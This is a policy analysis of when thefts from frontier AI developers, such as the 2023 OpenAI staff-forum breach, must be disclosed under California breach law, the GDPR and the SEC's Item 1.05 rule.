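# Which security incidents at AI developers should trigger mandatory disclosure?

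## What an AI developer can lose and what a disclosure rule must specify

Mandatory incident disclosure laws require a company to tell others when someone has broken into its systems or copied its information. The United States has separate rules to protect consumers, investors, critical infrastructure and defense information, and a newer group of laws covers frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Legislators often define these developers as those that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. Each rule has its own trigger, the set of facts that creates a duty to report, and a serious theft can fail to meet any of them.

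### The 2023 breach at OpenAI

In early 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technologies. The intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff at an all-hands meeting in April 2023 and also told the board, but they did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. The public learned of the theft in July 2024 from a New York Times article, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser also ran as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024).

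Two people familiar with the incident told the Times that the executives decided against a public statement because no information about customers or partners had been stolen. The executives also saw no threat to national security because they believed the intruder was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. Neither reason depends on what the stolen design details might be worth to a competitor or a foreign laboratory.

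The stakes were arguably low at the time. Daniela Amodei, the president of the rival developer Anthropic, told the Times in 2024 that Anthropic's latest technology would probably not do great harm in someone else's hands. But she was judging the models of 2024, and two years later *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026) cited documents in which the leading companies warn that their systems might soon help amateurs carry out bioterror attacks.

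Much about the breach is still unknown. OpenAI told Business Insider that the intruder had no government affiliation and that the breach had not affected any source code repositories (*OpenAI's latest reputation problem*, 2024). It told Jackson that it had found and fixed the underlying problem (*OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*, 2024). These statements do not establish which discussions the intruder copied, how long the access lasted, whether anyone else received the material, or what evidence persuaded the company that it was dealing with a lone individual. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, describes the loss in her testimony as one of "algorithmic secrets", but she cites the Times article for this, so her testimony does not independently confirm it.

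The chronology is also unclear. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, has said he wrote an internal memo about weak security a few weeks before a "major security incident", according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Times that the company had dealt with the 2023 breach before Aschenbrenner joined. Both statements can be true only if there were two incidents, and public information doesn't establish whether there were.

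### What a thief can take

Developers guard a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, more closely than any other asset. Whoever copies them can run the model. Toner puts the file for a leading model at several terabytes, which makes exfiltration (unauthorized copying out of the company's systems) difficult but possible. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) found that a thief would also need only computing power and the model's architecture. Computing power at the time cost less than half a cent for every thousand tokens, or word fragments, that a model produced, and the thief might work out the architecture from the weights. Training the same model from scratch costs far more; RAND cited reported costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief also escapes the developer's supervision. A developer that serves its model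 over the internet can watch for misuse and close accounts, but the NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, has noted that monitoring is harder when people run a model on their own machines.

Design secrets are non-public knowledge of how a company builds and trains its models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), the fullest study of them, calls them algorithmic insights and sorts them by stage of work. Some concern training, such as a new architecture or a better way of cleaning data. Others improve a model after its main training or make it cheaper to run. The paper's definition excludes weights and raw datasets. Defining the category in a statute would be harder. The knowledge sits in code, documents, chat messages, staff forums and people's heads, and some of it fits into a few sentences.

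A few sentences describing an algorithm can be worth a great deal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved about every eight months the computing power that language models needed for a given level of performance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a similar rate in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, estimating that the cost of a given level of model intelligence falls roughly fourfold a year. He has also spoken of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", as reported in Mezha's *Anthropic asks the US government to protect American AI companies*. He was asking for government protection at the time, and the $100 million is more a figure of speech than a valuation.

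Stolen weights give a thief one finished model, whereas a stolen training method provides nothing to run immediately but can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that uses people's ratings of answers to make a model more useful. If someone had stolen it before its inventors published it, the advantage would have carried over from one generation of models to the next. The thief still needs chips, data and capable engineers, and some secrets lose their value within weeks because other laboratories find the same thing.

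But a thief without those resources can sell the secret to someone who has them. This weakens OpenAI's second reason for silence, that the intruder was a private individual, because someone else may now have the material taken in 2023.

Design secrets are also easier to lose without noticing. RAND counted the size of model weights as an advantage for the defender, since a company can monitor or block a transfer of terabytes. A copied paragraph is too small to catch this way. A company can report a loss only if it finds out about it, and it may often not find out when design secrets are taken.

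Source code overlaps with design secrets because it contains the methods in working form. A complete training system can run to tens of thousands of lines, and a thief who has the code doesn't have to rebuild it from a description. OpenAI's statement about its repositories matters because, if it is right, the intruder took discussions of the technology but not the programs. Repositories often also contain credentials, such as access keys and the certificates that prove an app is genuine, which are dangerous because of what they let a thief do. After malware copied some credentials from OpenAI's repositories in 2026, the company announced in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) that it was replacing its certificates as a precaution against counterfeit apps.

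People disagree about how much training data is worth protecting. RAND gave it a lower priority in 2024 because developers often scrape it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, and so do not control it exclusively. An article that OODA Loop excerpted after news of the OpenAI breach argued the opposite, because turning raw text into usable training material takes an enormous amount of human work that companies can only partly automate. The second view probably fits current training data better. Toner's list of training data in 2026 includes carefully curated examples written by people and large collections of human ratings. A rival cannot scrape either from the web, but a thief can train a competing model on them directly.

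User data differs from all of these in who gets hurt. It includes conversations with a chatbot, account details, and files that business customers upload. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer whom Jackson quotes, warned that the files may contain legally privileged documents or the trade secrets of industrial and pharmaceutical companies. A thief can use them for fraud, extortion or espionage against people who had no say in the developer's security. When weights or design secrets are stolen, the developer is hurt first, and it has its own reasons both to fix the problem and to keep quiet. Any harm to the public comes later, when someone else uses what was taken, and is much harder to trace.

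### Six questions for any disclosure rule

Anyone who drafts or applies a disclosure rule has to settle six questions. The 2023 breach is a useful test case because it involved the theft of design secrets and, as far as anyone has reported, nothing else.

1. **Which companies does the rule cover?** A drafter can select them by stock exchange listing, by industry, by government contract or by the computing power they use in training. OpenAI was privately held in 2023, which already takes it outside some rules. Suppliers are a further difficulty. When hackers seized four terabytes of data in 2026 from Mercor, which provides training data to leading developers, the victim was not a frontier developer at all.

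2. **Which information?** The rule may protect personal data, weights, design secrets, or anything whose loss would matter to investors. A rule that lists only personal data and weights cannot reach the 2023 breach, however strict it is in other respects.

3. **Which events?** Unauthorized access is a wider category than confirmed copying, and a drafter may also include near misses, events that could have led to a reportable loss but did not. Some losses involve no break-in. Toner notes that researchers often carry design secrets to a new employer in their heads, so a rule that covered every loss would have companies reporting resignations. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, is also awkward. Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its models to distillation attempts by three Chinese firms, all of them made through accounts on its ordinary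 commercial service. In the 2023 case the intruder both gained access and copied material, so most definitions of an event would fit.

4. **Must there be harm?** Some rules contain a harm condition, which makes an incident reportable only if it has caused a stated injury or loss. The condition spares everyone a flood of trivial reports. It suits design secrets badly, because the damage may consist of a rival's next model being somewhat better than it would have been, and nobody outside the rival can observe that. No injury from the 2023 theft has come to light.

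5. **When does the clock start?** The time allowed for a report may run from discovery, from the moment the company reasonably believes that something happened, or from a formal determination that the incident qualifies. The last of these gives the company some control over the date, since it decides when to finish its own assessment. The date on which OpenAI discovered the breach is not public. The staff meeting in April 2023 is the only fixed point.

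6. **Who is told?** The possible recipients include a government body, the people whose information was taken, and the public at large. OpenAI told its employees and its directors, and nobody outside.

### Confidential reports, individual notices and public disclosure

The last question needs more care than it usually gets because the three recipients need the information for different purposes. After the OpenAI breach, the Center for AI Policy's *OpenAI's Undisclosed Security Breach* called for a law and urged developers to promptly disclose "any breaches or vulnerabilities to the public". Taken literally, that would have a company announce a vulnerability before fixing it.

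A confidential report goes to a government body, which uses it to investigate and to warn others but does not publish it. An agency that receives reports from several developers can notice that the same intruder has breached more than one of them and alert the rest. It can also check a company's own conclusions. In 2023, OpenAI's executives concluded that an intruder had no known foreign ties, so they did not call the FBI, which was better placed to find out whether that was true.

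An individual notice goes to the people or businesses affected so that they can protect themselves by changing a password, watching an account or installing an update. On the reported facts, OpenAI had no customer or partner to notify after the 2023 breach. When the company announced in 2026 that credentials had been stolen, it had again found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data, but Mac users needed to know that they had to update their OpenAI apps by June 12. OpenAI posted the announcement on its website, so it also served as public disclosure.

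Public disclosure, such as a securities filing or a press statement, lets investors, customers and legislators judge the company. In the OpenAI case, five members of the U.S. Senate (2024) cited the Times article in a letter to Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, eighteen days after it was published. They asked what OpenAI was doing to stop foreign adversaries from stealing its models, research or intellectual property. They could have asked more than a year earlier had they known about the incident. None of their twelve questions was about why the company had told no agency.

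Publication also has drawbacks that a confidential report mostly avoids. Toner, writing about transparency in AI development generally and not about breaches, considers public disclosure the most informative kind but a poor fit for commercially sensitive material or matters of national security. She suggests disclosing national security matters to government, and sees a role for independent auditors who inspect sensitive material on the company's premises under a non-disclosure agreement. The problem is acute for stolen design secrets, because an investigator needs to know which training method the intruder copied, but publishing that detail would show every other competitor where to look.

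## Breach-notification laws for personal data

Breach-notification laws require an organization that loses control of people's personal information to tell those people, a regulator, or both. California enacted the first one in the United States in 2002, and every state now has its own. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, imposes a similar duty. These laws are more likely to apply to an AI developer than any other disclosure rule, because every company with users or employees holds personal information. Neither California's law nor the GDPR covers the theft of design secrets alone, but both can apply if the stolen files also contain personal information.

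### California Civil Code section 1798.82

California's statute applies to any person or business, of any size, that does business in the state and owns or licenses computerized data that includes personal information. The current text, in GovBuddy's *SB 446* (2025), defines a breach as the "unauthorized acquisition of computerized data" that compromises the security, confidentiality or integrity of personal information. A company must give notice if it reasonably believes that someone acquired the information, even if it has no proof.

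The definition of personal information is a closed list. One branch covers a person's name together with at least one of the following:

- a Social Security number, or a number from a government document such as a driver's license or passport
- a financial account or card number, with any code needed to get into the account
- medical, health insurance, biometric or genetic information
- data from automated license plate readers

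The other branch covers a username or email address together with a password or security answer that would give access to an online account. Encrypted information counts only if the thief probably also has the key.

Until the end of 2025, California required companies to notify people "in the most expedient time possible and without unreasonable delay". Many companies took more than a year, according to *SB 446 (Hurtado)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill that changed the rule. Since January 2026, companies have had 30 calendar days from discovering the breach or learning of it from someone else. They may take longer if law enforcement needs the delay, or if they are still working out the scope of the breach and restoring their systems. The second exception is broad, so 30 days is more of a default than a hard limit.

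A company that has to notify more than 500 California residents about a single breach must also send a sample of the notice to the state attorney general within 15 calendar days of notifying the residents. The law firm Pillsbury notes that this duty dates from 2012 but had no deadline before SB 446. The attorney general posts the samples online in *Search Data Security Breaches*, so notices to individuals about large breaches also become public. The Assembly committee counted more than 240 such breaches in 2025 by its hearing in late June.

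DWT's *California*, a law firm's summary of California's breach-notification statute, confirms that a company cannot avoid giving notice by concluding that the breach will probably harm no one.

### GDPR Articles 33 and 34

The GDPR defines personal data much more widely, as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, so an email address by itself usually counts. A breach is any security failure that leads to the destruction, loss, alteration or unauthorized disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorized access to it, as Thomas Helbing's *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)* summarizes Article 4(12). Unauthorized access alone is enough, and a breach doesn't require an attacker.

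Article 33 of the GDPR, reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Art. 33 GDPR*, requires a company to report a breach to the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. Article 34 requires the company to tell the affected people only when the risk is high. California instead requires companies to notify affected individuals in every case, and the state only when the breach meets the 500-person threshold. The GDPR has no such threshold, so a breach that affects one person can be reportable.

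Two further provisions make the short deadline workable. A company that does not yet have all the facts can supply them in phases. It must also record every personal data breach, including those it decides not to report, so that the authority can check its judgment later. Section 1798.82 does not require such records, so a Californian company that wrongly decides a breach is not reportable may have no record of that decision.

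The European Commission has proposed extending the EU's current 72-hour notification deadline to 96 hours and limiting reports to higher-risk incidents, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reported that member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026, but that talks could not begin until the Parliament had settled its own.

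### Applying the two laws to the 2023 breach

California's law did not require OpenAI to notify anyone of the theft from its staff forum, because the stolen material was not personal information as the statute defines it. The statute's list of personal information does not include discussions of model architecture or the names of the engineers who took part in them. The theft did meet most of the law's conditions, since OpenAI did business in the state, an intruder copied material from its systems, and the statute does not require anyone to have suffered harm.

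The executives' focus on customers and partners was slightly narrower than the legal test, because the statute protects any California resident, including employees.

The GDPR comes closer to covering this incident, because forum posts normally carry their authors' names, and a name attached to a post is personal data. But the regulation applies to companies based outside the EU mainly when they offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behavior, and an American company's internal forum does neither. Even if the GDPR had applied, OpenAI could have argued that it didn't have to report the breach because losing some engineers' names and technical opinions was unlikely to put those engineers at risk. A report under Article 33 would have described the people and records affected, without having to identify any training methods that a thief copied.

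Small changes in the facts would alter the result. The table covers cases in which the intruder copied unencrypted files containing the same design discussions and one additional item.

| Additional item in the stolen files | California | GDPR, where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' names and company-issued staff numbers | No notice | Report to the authority unless risk is unlikely |
| Employees' names with Social Security or passport numbers | Notice to each affected California resident | Report to the authority, and probably notice to the employees |
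| An employee's email address with a working password for an online account | Notice to that employee | Probably a report to the authority |
| Users' conversations without names or account details | Usually no notice | Depends on whether someone could identify the users |
| Named users' conversations about their health | Probably notice, because the list includes medical information | Report to the authority, and probably notice to the users |

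California counts an identification number only if it comes from a government document, so a staff number issued by OpenAI would not be enough to require notification.

None of these changes would produce a useful account of the design theft. An employee whose passport number was in the files would receive a letter about the exposure of that number. California requires the letter to include a general description of the incident if the company can give one, but a sentence about unauthorized access to an internal messaging system would probably meet that requirement. The attorney general would receive this description only if the company had to notify more than 500 Californians.

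### Two cases in which OpenAI notified users

The ChatGPT bug of March 20, 2023 exposed user data without any theft. OpenAI stored user information in Redis, an open-source program for data that a service needs to retrieve quickly. If OpenAI's server canceled a request at the wrong moment, the reply could stay in a shared connection and go to the next person whose request used it. A change OpenAI made at 1 a.m. Pacific time sharply increased the number of cancellations.

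A bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* reported that the bug might also have exposed the payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. These details were names, email addresses, payment addresses, card types, expiration dates and the last four digits of card numbers. OpenAI contacted the affected subscribers and published its explanation within the week.

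California law probably did not require those notices, because the last four digits of a card are not a card number and do not give access to an account. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, took a stricter view under the GDPR. It found that the incident had affected 440 users in Italy and that OpenAI should have reported it to the Garante directly, according to Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces 15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025). The Garante thought OpenAI should have reported to the authority in every European country whose residents were involved. OpenAI said in the later court case that the Garante had stepped in after reading about the breach in the press.

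In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million for the missing report and four other alleged violations, including training on personal data without a legal basis. The Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's court of first instance, annulled the order on March 18, 2026 because the Garante no longer had jurisdiction. Ireland's authority had recognized OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's EU establishment in February 2024, and the court held that the Garante should then have handed over the unfinished case. The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken Article 33. That question will presumably go to the Irish authority, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026).

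The other case began at a supplier, Mixpanel, which OpenAI used to analyze traffic on its website for software developers. Mixpanel learned on November 9, 2025 that an attacker had exported a dataset from its systems. It told OpenAI that it was investigating, and on November 25 it handed over the affected data. OpenAI published a notice the next day. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), the dataset may have included names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account identifiers, but no passwords, payment details or conversations. OpenAI did not publish how many people were affected. In December it corrected the notice to add that some ChatGPT users were among them.

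This data counts as personal under the GDPR but not under California's statute, which covers an email address only together with a password or security answer. The GDPR requires a report to the authorities unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. OpenAI warned that attackers could use the data for phishing, meaning messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money, so it would struggle to argue that risk was unlikely, and a report was probably compulsory. Individual notices were compulsory only if the risk was high, which is doubtful for names and email addresses. OpenAI notified everyone affected anyway, without citing any law.

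The sixteen days between Mixpanel's discovery and the handover also matter to developers that rely on suppliers. California requires a business that holds someone else's data to tell the owner immediately after discovering that an intruder has acquired personal information. The GDPR requires a supplier to tell its customer about a breach without undue delay. OpenAI's notice doesn't give the date of Mixpanel's first warning, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the GDPR's 72 hours OpenAI had used when it received the data.

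### Why the laws leave out design secrets

These laws can require developers to disclose minor incidents but not more serious ones. A developer may have to report a stolen list of email addresses to a European regulator within three days. In California, the exposure of one employee's email address and password can require a notice. Neither law requires a developer to report the theft of a training method that took years of research. In the spring of 2023, OpenAI told subscribers that strangers might have seen four digits of their card numbers, but it did not publicly disclose the theft from its staff forum.

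Defenders of the existing laws can reasonably reply that the laws exist so that people can protect themselves. The Assembly committee's analysis describes California's law this way and gives the examples of changing a password, watching a bank account and freezing credit. The required contents of a notice fit the same purpose. If a breach at the notifying company exposes Social Security or driver's license numbers, any identity theft protection the company offers must be free and last at least twelve months. A ChatGPT user who learned that someone had stolen a training method could do nothing with the information.

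The reply is right about individual notices, and it is a sound reason not to add design secrets to California's list. It is a much weaker argument against telling a government body. Under Article 33, companies already report first to an authority, which can investigate them and check their assessment of the risk. A data protection authority would be the wrong place to report a stolen training method, since its job is to protect people's data, but a legislature could name an agency that deals with espionage instead.

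Notification may reduce identity theft, but the evidence is limited. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti, 2011) relies on American states having adopted their laws in different years. It compares identity theft reports to the Federal Trade Commission before and after adoption, from 2002 to 2009, and estimates that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. An earlier version, with fewer years of data, found no statistically significant effect. Many victims also never complain to the commission, and many who do cannot say how the thief got their details.

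A reduction of 6.1% is modest, and it could have two causes. People who receive a notice may protect themselves, or companies may improve their security to avoid the embarrassment and cost of sending one. Only the effect on companies could carry over to design secrets, and the study's estimate does not separate the two effects. The effect on companies would also depend heavily on publicity, so a confidential report to an agency might give a developer much less reason to spend on security than a public notice does.

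## The SEC rule on material cybersecurity incidents

Since December 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, has required public companies to report material cybersecurity incidents under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form they use to announce important events between regular reports. Unlike the breach-notification laws, the rule covers design secrets such as training methods, whose theft may matter a great deal to investors even if no personal data is taken. But it applies only to companies that report to the SEC, and each company decides for itself whether a theft was material.

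### What counts as an incident

The SEC (2023) defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorized occurrence, or a series of related ones, on or through a company's information systems that "jeopardizes the confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of those systems or of any information on them. The definition does not list protected categories of information, so it covers a description of a model's architecture as well as a Social Security number. Access that puts confidentiality at risk is enough, even without proof of copying.

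The rule covers information systems a company uses as well as those it owns. Some commenters wanted an exemption for systems run by other firms, but the SEC refused, reasoning that investors would still consider a serious breach important if the data sat on another firm's server. If the files stolen from the data supplier Mercor in 2026 included a listed developer's training data, that developer had to assess whether the theft was material, as it would for any other incident. It generally did not have to seek information from Mercor outside their normal channels of communication.

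The rule's definition of an incident includes a series of related occurrences, which matters for slow thefts. If an intruder copies one research document a week for six months, the thefts are probably one incident, and the company should judge whether they are material as a group.

A researcher who takes a memorized training method to a new employer has not caused an incident under the rule, because nothing unauthorized happened on a computer system. Distillation is harder to classify. The distiller uses an account bought from the developer, usually in breach of the terms of service, and the rule's definition does not specify whether such a breach makes the use unauthorized.

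### The materiality test

In securities law, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. The Supreme Court set out this test in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), where it also described a material fact as one that would have "significantly altered the 'total mix' of information made available". In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a case about merger talks, the Court held that the materiality of an event that might never happen depends on how probable it is and how large it would be for the company as a whole. A stolen training method raises the same difficulty, because the thief may never manage to use it and any damage comes later.

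Some commenters asked for a numerical trigger, such as a percentage of revenue. The SEC declined because some serious harms, such as damage to a company's reputation, are hard to quantify. It added that a theft of information might be material even if it looks minor in financial terms. Its examples of a material impact include harm to a company's competitiveness, which is the most likely result of losing design secrets. It also reminded companies to resolve doubts about materiality in favor of investors.

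Item 1.05 does not require harm to have already occurred, since a reasonably likely future impact is enough. But a company still has to predict the harm to know whether it must report, and that prediction is very uncertain for design secrets.

### Deadline, contents and delay

A company must file within four business days of determining that an incident is material. It must make that determination "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident. The SEC's examples of unreasonable delay include postponing a board committee's meeting beyond the usual time and extending the company's internal deadlines for assessing an incident. A company also cannot wait for a complete investigation if it already knows enough to judge materiality, as it may when an intruder has reached what it considers its "crown jewels", which at a frontier developer would very likely include training code.

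Warning the FBI or another developer does not trigger the SEC's filing deadline, because sharing information about a threat is not in itself a determination that an incident is material. A company can therefore send a confidential warning on the first day and continue its assessment.

The filing must describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its material or reasonably likely impact on the company. If the company does not yet know some of this, it files what it has and amends the filing later. The SEC had proposed that companies also state whether anyone had stolen data and whether the incident was ongoing, but it dropped both requirements after commenters warned that detailed filings could help attackers. Other commenters wanted companies to report every loss of intellectual property, but under the final rule companies report such losses only if they judge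 them material.

A developer could comply by reporting that an intruder had copied confidential research and that the loss might weaken its competitive position. It would not have to name the training method, so a government investigator would learn very little from the filing.

The US Attorney General can delay a filing by notifying the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay lasts up to 30 days, and the Attorney General can extend it by another 30. In extraordinary circumstances, the Attorney General can add a final 60 days, but only for risks to national security. Any delay beyond 120 days requires an SEC order.

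Failing to file has limited consequences. The SEC can bring a case against the company, but the failure alone does not violate Rule 10b-5, the main antifraud rule and the usual basis for shareholder lawsuits. The company can also still use a shorter form when it next sells securities.

### Which AI developers must file

Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have been public for years, so Item 1.05 covers thefts from their AI laboratories. Two more developers came under the rule in 2026. SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June, and Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

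A company going public becomes subject to 8-K requirements when its registration statement takes effect, normally just before trading begins, not when it files the statement. Anthropic (2026) announced on October 26 that it had filed its Form S-1, the registration statement for a first public sale of shares, and noted that the statement was not yet effective. If someone had stolen its training code that week, Item 1.05 would not have applied. Anthropic would still have had to disclose a material theft in the S-1 before selling shares, because a company is liable to buyers for material omissions from its offering documents. Now that Anthropic is listed, the same theft would require an 8-K.

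OpenAI had confidentially submitted a draft S-1 by June 8, 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). Telecompaper's *OpenAI submits confidential filing for IPO* reported that the company had not decided when to go public. A confidential draft creates no duty to file 8-Ks. As far as public reports show, OpenAI has not listed its shares since, so Item 1.05 still does not apply to it.

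Foreign companies listed in the United States have a lighter duty. They report a material incident to the SEC on Form 6-K only if they have already disclosed it abroad, to a stock exchange, or to their security holders.

OpenAI did not owe investors a filing about the 2023 breach, both because it was privately held and because Item 1.05 did not yet exist. Had it been a public company under today's rule, the theft from its staff forum would have counted as an incident, and its executives would have had to decide whether the theft was material. That would have required estimating what the copied discussions were worth to a rival, and the executives' reasons for keeping quiet would not have settled the question.

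### A worked example

Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026. Suppose a thief steals a training method from a developer with these figures and passes it to a rival. The rival may then catch up sooner and take some of the developer's customers.

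A rough estimate of the loss is the product of four numbers: the developer's monthly revenue (about $5.67 billion), the months of lead it loses, the share of revenue that moves to the rival in those months, and the probability that the rival can use the method. The inputs in the table are illustrative assumptions. In the last row, the same laboratory belongs to a parent company with quarterly revenue of $100 billion.

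| Case | Months of lead lost | Revenue that moves | Probability | Expected loss | Share of the filing company's quarterly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valuable method, capable rival | 3 | 10% | 50% | $850 million | 5% |
| Method that others would soon discover | 1 | 2% | 25% | $28 million | 0.2% |
| Valuable method, laboratory inside a large parent | 3 | 10% of the laboratory's revenue | 50% | $850 million | 0.85% |

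Accountants often use 5%, usually of profit, as a rough initial threshold for materiality, although the law sets no such figure. The first theft is probably material. If it cost the developer $850 million in revenue and expenses stayed the same, the quarterly operating loss would rise to about $1.4 billion. The second is probably immaterial unless another fact about it would matter to investors, such as evidence that the intruder still had access.

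Profit is a poor measure of materiality for a company this close to breaking even, because even the $28 million in the second case equals 5% of Anthropic's operating loss.

One quarter's revenue probably understates what investors care about, because the method would also help the rival's later models and the share price depends heavily on growth. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. CBS News reported that the stock market briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion on its first day. A 1% fall from that level would be $20 billion, more than the quarter's revenue. But the share price moved by much more than 1% that day without any news of a theft.

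The larger weakness is that the company supplies every assumption. If its executives expect 2% of revenue, rather than 10%, to move to the rival, the expected loss in the first case falls to $170 million, or 1% of quarterly revenue. An outsider could hardly prove them wrong, and Item 1.05 does not require a company to tell anyone that it has judged an incident immaterial.

The third case applies to Google DeepMind, which belongs to Alphabet, and to the AI laboratories at Microsoft and Meta. The parent files the 8-K, so the theft has to matter to the parent's shareholders. The same theft could be reportable at Anthropic but not at a company that earns most of its money from advertising or business software. A careful lawyer would look beyond the 0.85%, because investors in these companies follow their position in AI closely and the SEC expects companies to weigh competitiveness and reputation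 alongside the figures. Still, a materiality test gives the largest companies the most room to stay silent about a theft, even though a stolen method is just as useful to a foreign laboratory when it comes from a large company.

### The Microsoft and F5 filings

No frontier developer is known to have filed under Item 1.05 over stolen training methods. The closest precedents involve ordinary software.

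Microsoft filed a report with the SEC on January 19, 2024, a week after it detected state-backed hackers in its corporate email. It reported that they had copied messages and documents from a small percentage of employee accounts, including those of senior leaders and of security and legal staff. In March it amended the filing to report that the hackers had used information from the emails to get, or try to get, into some of its source code repositories and internal systems.

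In both versions of the filing, Microsoft said that the incident had not materially affected its operations, and that it had not determined whether the incident was reasonably likely to affect its finances. Microsoft therefore disclosed the breach under Item 1.05 without saying it was material. A company of its size could probably have justified not disclosing it. The case also suggests why a first assessment can understate an incident, since the hackers' interest in source code became public only seven weeks later.

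F5, which makes networking and security products, is a closer match because engineering information was the main loss. On August 9, 2025, it learned that a state-backed intruder was in its systems. The intruder had copied part of the source code for BIG-IP, F5's main product line, and information about security flaws F5 had not yet announced. On September 12, the Justice Department determined that a delay in public disclosure was warranted. F5 filed its 8-K on October 15, 67 days after discovering the intrusion.

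The delay provision probably accounts for only about half of that time. If F5 used one full 30-day delay, its filing was originally due on September 15, which means F5 determined that the incident was material around September 9, a month after discovering it. F5 may have needed that month to investigate, but a company can take that long before the four-day filing period begins.

A thief with F5's source code could look for ways to attack F5's customers, who needed to install updates. This gave F5 a reason to disclose the theft, one that an AI developer might not have after losing a training method.

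### How often companies file

Filings about material incidents are rare. Roughly 8,000 companies file with the SEC, but it counted only 35 Form 8-K filings from 2022, before Item 1.05 existed, that disclosed such incidents. It also cited a figure of 188 breaches that public companies disclosed in 2021.

More recent figures come from *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), a letter in which the American Bankers Association, Bank Policy Institute, SIFMA, Independent Community Bankers of America and Institute of International Bankers ask the SEC to abolish Item 1.05. By their count, Item 1.05 filings fell by more than half from 2024 to 2025, and companies made about 50 cybersecurity filings under Item 8.01, a voluntary item for other events, after an SEC official clarified the rules in May 2024. These figures show the direction of change, but they come from groups that want the item abolished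 and do not include a total for Item 1.05.

The official, Erik Gerding, then head of the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance, had asked companies to stop using Item 1.05 for immaterial incidents because it confused investors. If companies did as he asked, one would expect the fall in Item 1.05 filings and the rise in Item 8.01 filings. The associations argue that this shift makes Item 1.05 unnecessary, since companies are disclosing incidents without it. But the shift is weak evidence that companies would promptly disclose material incidents if nothing required them to.

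### The petition to rescind Item 1.05

In May 2025, the same five associations filed a *Joint Petition for Rulemaking* asking the SEC to rescind the item. They renewed the request in an April 2026 letter as part of the SEC's wider review of disclosure rules.

Their main complaint is that a company may have to announce an incident while it is still fighting the intruder, which can alert the attacker and attract others. Banks must already follow at least ten federal rules for confidential incident reports, and the associations think public filings undermine the cooperation that those reports are meant to support. They also consider the Attorney General's delay too narrow and too complicated to obtain within four business days. Criminals have exploited the rule by threatening to report victims to the SEC unless they pay a ransom. A company that files early also makes statements about facts that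 may change, and shareholders' lawyers and insurers can later use those statements against it.

The extortion problem and the risk of alerting an intruder are both real. But the SEC considered the second risk in 2023 and responded by reducing what companies must disclose. It concluded that investors' need for prompt information justified the remaining risk. Many of the associations' arguments also apply only to banks, whose regulators already receive confidential reports. An AI developer may have no equivalent regulator for stolen design secrets, so removing Item 1.05 could leave it with no disclosure duty.

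The main argument for keeping the item is that disclosure was poor before it existed. The SEC found that companies disclosed too few incidents despite its 2011 and 2018 guidance, and that their disclosures varied widely in timing and detail. It also cited evidence that late disclosure leaves shares mispriced, which lets people who know about a breach trade at other investors' expense.

The associations reply that investors would still have Item 8.01, the SEC's general disclosure rules, and Regulation FD, which stops companies from giving important information only to selected investors. None of these fully replaces Item 1.05. Item 8.01 is voluntary, and a company can comply with Regulation FD by not telling anyone about an incident. A company could often wait until its next regular report, and that wait may soon get longer. In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies report every six months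 instead of every quarter, according to Paul, Weiss' *SEC Proposes Semiannual Reporting Option* (2026).

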